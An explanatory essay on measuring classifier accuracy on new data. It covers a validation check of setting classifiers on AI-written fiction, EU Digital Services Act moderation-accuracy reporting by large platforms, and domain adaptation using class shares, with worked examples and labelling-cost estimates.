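A reader can work out from this table that about 61,000 comments are toxic, not the 100,000 the classifier flagged. The table also shows that flags are much less reliable under sports articles, and the football threads in the source data suggest why. It would therefore be a mistake to compare toxicity in sport and politics by counting flags. The team can't fully correct such a comparison yet because it hasn't measured recall for each section.

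### A check on 600 AI-written sentences

*How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of this kind. The paper examines how stories by language models differ from human fiction in their use of setting. Its classifiers, one for English and one for German, sort sentences into five categories. These include "action space", which characters move through, "perceived space", which conveys a mood, and "no space", for sentences without a setting.

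The classifiers had been trained on human fiction, so AI-written stories were a new domain. Two annotators therefore labelled 600 sentences from the stories, covering four language models and both languages. They agreed on 79.2% of the sentences and settled the rest by discussion. The classifiers matched the final labels on 78.0% of the sentences, almost as often as the annotators had agreed with each other.

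The researchers also reported accuracy for each combination of model and language. Each cell covers 75 sentences, which gives the approximate 95% intervals in brackets:

| Author of the sentences | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 81% (71–89%) | 85% (76–92%) |
| Gemma 3 | 77% (67–85%) | 85% (76–92%) |
| Llama 3.3 | 77% (67–85%) | 83% (73–90%) |
| Mistral 3.2 | 72% (61–81%) | 63% (51–73%) |

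The average of 78% would have hidden the low accuracy on Mistral's German sentences. Rohrbacher and colleagues traced this low accuracy to sentences that were ungrammatical or made no sense. The annotators labelled these "no space", but the German classifier had been trained only on well-formed prose and tended to assign them a kind of space. Mistral's English sentences also have the lowest accuracy in their column, but with 75 sentences per cell, that difference could be due to chance.

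The results by class look worse. Recall for "no space" was 59% on the AI-written sentences, compared with 90% in English and 93% in German on held-out human fiction. But much of this drop may come from the way the researchers drew the sample. They call it stratified, and the published precision and recall figures imply that it contains exactly 120 sentences for each of the five labels the classifiers assigned. If the classifiers labelled more than a fifth of all sentences in the stories "no space", the sample contains too few of the sentences they correctly gave that label, and the unweighted recall is too low. For example, if half of all sentences received that label and the rest were spread evenly over the other four, recall would be about 85%. The share of sentences that received each label across the stories would show how much of the drop comes from the sampling.

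The check does support one of the study's main findings. The classifier labelled about 47% of the opening sentences in GPT 4.1's English stories as perceived space, compared with 19% in human fiction. In the check, 71% of the "perceived space" labels were right. Even if only 71% of GPT 4.1's "perceived space" labels were right, its share would be about 33%, still far above 19%.

### Model cards and checklists

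Bender and Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 to describe who wrote the texts in a dataset, in which variety of a language, and who annotated them. Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 to describe a model's intended uses and report its test results, broken down by group where possible. Neither requires results on the user's own data. A developer usually writes the model card before others reuse the model, so it can't include results on data that only those users have. Chen, Card and Jurafsky (2022), in *Modular Domain Adaptation*, therefore advise users to label enough of their own data to measure accuracy on it, rather than rely on the developer's figures.

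Newer checklists for prompted models focus mostly on the model and the prompt. In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) say that researchers reporting a task at which a language model failed should give at least the model, the date, the means of access, all settings and the complete prompt. These details help others find out whether the cause was a poor prompt, a weak model or a refusal. The list doesn't include accuracy, so it would not be enough for a task that appeared to succeed.

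Under Camuffo and colleagues' protocol, researchers repeat the labelling with several prompts, runs and models, combine the results by a stated rule and report how much they vary. This shows whether the labels are stable, but stable labels can still be wrong. Camuffo and colleagues see the protocol as a way to reduce variation before other methods use validation data to correct the remaining bias.

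*A Methodological Guide* comes closest to requiring results on the target data. It calls for gold labels on a subset of the user's own texts, kept separate from any examples in the prompt. If the study compares periods or sources, the subset should cover each one. Researchers should also decide in advance what level of agreement with the gold labels is good enough for their purpose. Otherwise, they could keep revising the prompt and then call whatever score they reach sufficient.

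Desai and colleagues want journals to require definitions, prompts and validation results, much as journals already expect survey researchers to report their questions and sampling.

### What platforms disclose under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, although most small companies are exempt. The largest platforms must also break these figures down by official EU language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template, which the largest platforms first had to use for the second half of 2025.

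Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that the template includes accuracy, precision and recall, and the method used to calculate them. In principle, this goes further than the research checklists, because the figures should describe the content on which the platform uses its system. But the rules don't specify which data the platform must use to calculate accuracy.

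A platform could count every removal as correct unless a user successfully appeals. Suppose it removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal 200 of the wrongful removals, and the platform reverses 100. It could report an accuracy of 99%, although its precision is 90%. If it had granted only 50 of the appeals, the reported accuracy would have risen to 99.5%. Having people review a random sample of the removed posts again would avoid this problem.

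Appeals are not a good measure of the error rate in the other direction either. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed. People probably appeal more often when they think a decision is wrong, so the share of errors among all decisions could be much lower.

Measuring recall also requires a sample of posts that the platform left online, which is easy to overlook because the template refers to recall "for automatically removed content".

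#### The first reports in the common format

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports in the new format from eight large platforms. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

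The overall figures also reveal something about the data behind them. If a platform's accuracy, precision P and recall r all come from the same table of counts, they determine the share of violating items in that table. For every violating item, the system makes 1 − r misses and r(1 − P)/P false alarms on average, so

share of violating items = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − r) + r(1 − P)/P].

The last column applies this formula to the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected:

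| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | At most about 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | At most about 2% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
| YouTube, ads | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | 59% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 74% |
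| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible |

The platforms seem to have used very different data. Facebook's figures fit a sample of ordinary posts, few of which break the rules. TikTok's figures fit a collection in which nearly every item breaks them, such as posts that another system had already selected. Comparing the platforms' precision would therefore be misleading. X's figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.6%. With the same error rates, X's precision would have been 63% instead of 99.8% if only 1% of the items had broken the rules.

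A system that removed nothing would have matched YouTube's accuracy of 98.9% for user content on this data. Snapchat's accuracy, precision and recall can't all come from one table, because that precision and recall would mean an accuracy of at least 0.89. They may be averages over several systems or countries. The counts of true and false positives and negatives would make all of this clear, and a platform that has calculated the three figures already has those counts.

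#### Setting a target in advance

Agarwal and colleagues also argue that platforms should declare a target for precision and recall before the reporting period starts. At present, platforms only report what happened, so no figure can count as a failure. Successful appeals could then show that a platform had missed its target. If a platform promised that at most 1% of its removals would be wrong and later reversed 2% of them on appeal, no further sample would be needed to show the miss, provided nearly all of the reversals were justified.

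A low number of successful appeals doesn't show that a platform makes few errors, because it could also mean that few people appealed. A platform could also set its target so low that it would never miss it. Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring platforms to publish the same target they use internally and to explain any change to it.

### What producers can release

People who train a classifier can make it easier for others to adapt. Chen and colleagues studied this for cases where the producer can't share the training data, perhaps because of privacy or copyright, and the user has neither the labels nor the computing power to train a new model.

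Their main method lets the user enter the class shares of the new data. An ordinary classifier learns these shares from its training data, and they become mixed up with what it learns about the texts. Chen and colleagues separate the two during training:

p(y | x) = softmax(log s + f(x)W)

Here s contains the share of each class in the text's domain, f(x) is the text as a list of numbers, and W contains the learned weights. Softmax turns the results into probabilities that sum to 1. With two classes, the odds of "toxic" are the odds in the domain as a whole multiplied by the evidence from the text.

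Suppose a comment's wording multiplies the odds that it is toxic by 9. Where 10% of texts are toxic, the odds rise from 1:9 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. Where only 3% are toxic, the same wording gives a probability of 22%. The user only has to replace s, which requires a small labelled sample but no retraining. This resembles the correction for label shift, except that the producer has built it into the model.

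For simple word-based classifiers, Chen and colleagues add a second step that needs no labels. It takes each word's value and subtracts the share of texts in the domain that contain the word. "Football" then counts for less on a sports website, where it is common, than on a cookery website.

They tested both methods on four groups of datasets, holding out one domain at a time. The table shows average accuracy on the held-out domains, with 250 labelled texts from each where a method needs them:

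| | News framing | Period of scientific abstracts | Amazon ratings | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50.8% | 54.3% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| With new class shares and word adjustment | 53.2% | 56.8% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RoBERTa | 59.9% | 58.4% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| With new class shares | 61.3% | 59.9% | 77.2% | 81.9% |
| With further training instead | 68.3% | 61.5% | 78.5% | 83.1% |

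Using the new class shares raised RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 3 points. For news framing, 100 labels were enough to bring accuracy within a point of the level reached with the true shares. Further training on the same 250 texts worked better on all four groups, most clearly on news framing, but it requires access to the model's weights. It also gives every user a different model, so their results are harder to compare. These tests mainly measured accuracy, so a team that cares about rare toxic comments should check recall too.

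The choice of model mattered more than the new class shares. RoBERTa without adaptation was more accurate than the adapted logistic regression on all four groups. Chen and colleagues encourage producers to release both kinds of model, since some users need one that is easy to interpret, and to share the training data when they can.

A producer with data from several sources can also report accuracy on held-out domains, which gives later users a better idea of what to expect than accuracy on a random split. Accuracy on their own data may still be lower, because that data may be less familiar to the classifier than any of the held-out domains.

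### Whether the labelling costs too much

Most of a report takes little work, because the team already knows where its posts came from, which model and threshold it used, and how many comments it discarded. Labelling the new data takes the most work.

At 45 seconds per comment, the 2,000 labels in the specimen would take one annotator 25 hours, or 50 hours in total if a second annotator labelled the same comments. That is still much less work than labelling the 10,000 posts the team needed to build its classifier. The team can also use the labels to correct its estimate of the toxic share.

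Chen and colleagues show how to use a small sample both to adapt a model and to test it. The user splits the labelled texts in half, estimates the class shares from one half and measures accuracy on the other. The user then swaps the halves, repeats the process and averages the two results to estimate accuracy. For the final labelling, the user estimates the class shares from the whole sample.

A small project may not need a model. Labelling 3,000 comments by hand would take about 38 hours, and *A Methodological Guide* notes that manual annotation can be cheaper once researchers count the time they spend on training and testing prompts. Camuffo and colleagues add that researchers should not use a language model where its errors would cost more than it saves.

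The objection is stronger when somebody needs separate results for many groups. A platform with 24 languages and 10 types of violation has 240 combinations. At 200 labels each, it would need 48,000 labels, or 600 hours of work at the same pace, in every reporting period. Some combinations may not contain 200 relevant posts. Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring targets only for combinations with enough content for a meaningful check, and publishing the share of combinations that qualify.

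The research team can similarly limit its costs by measuring error rates only for the groups it wants to compare. One sample is enough to report a single figure for the whole newspaper. To claim that sports readers are ruder than politics readers, the team needs labels for comments from both sections, including unflagged ones. If it can't afford those labels, it can still publish the overall figure and list the comparison as untested.
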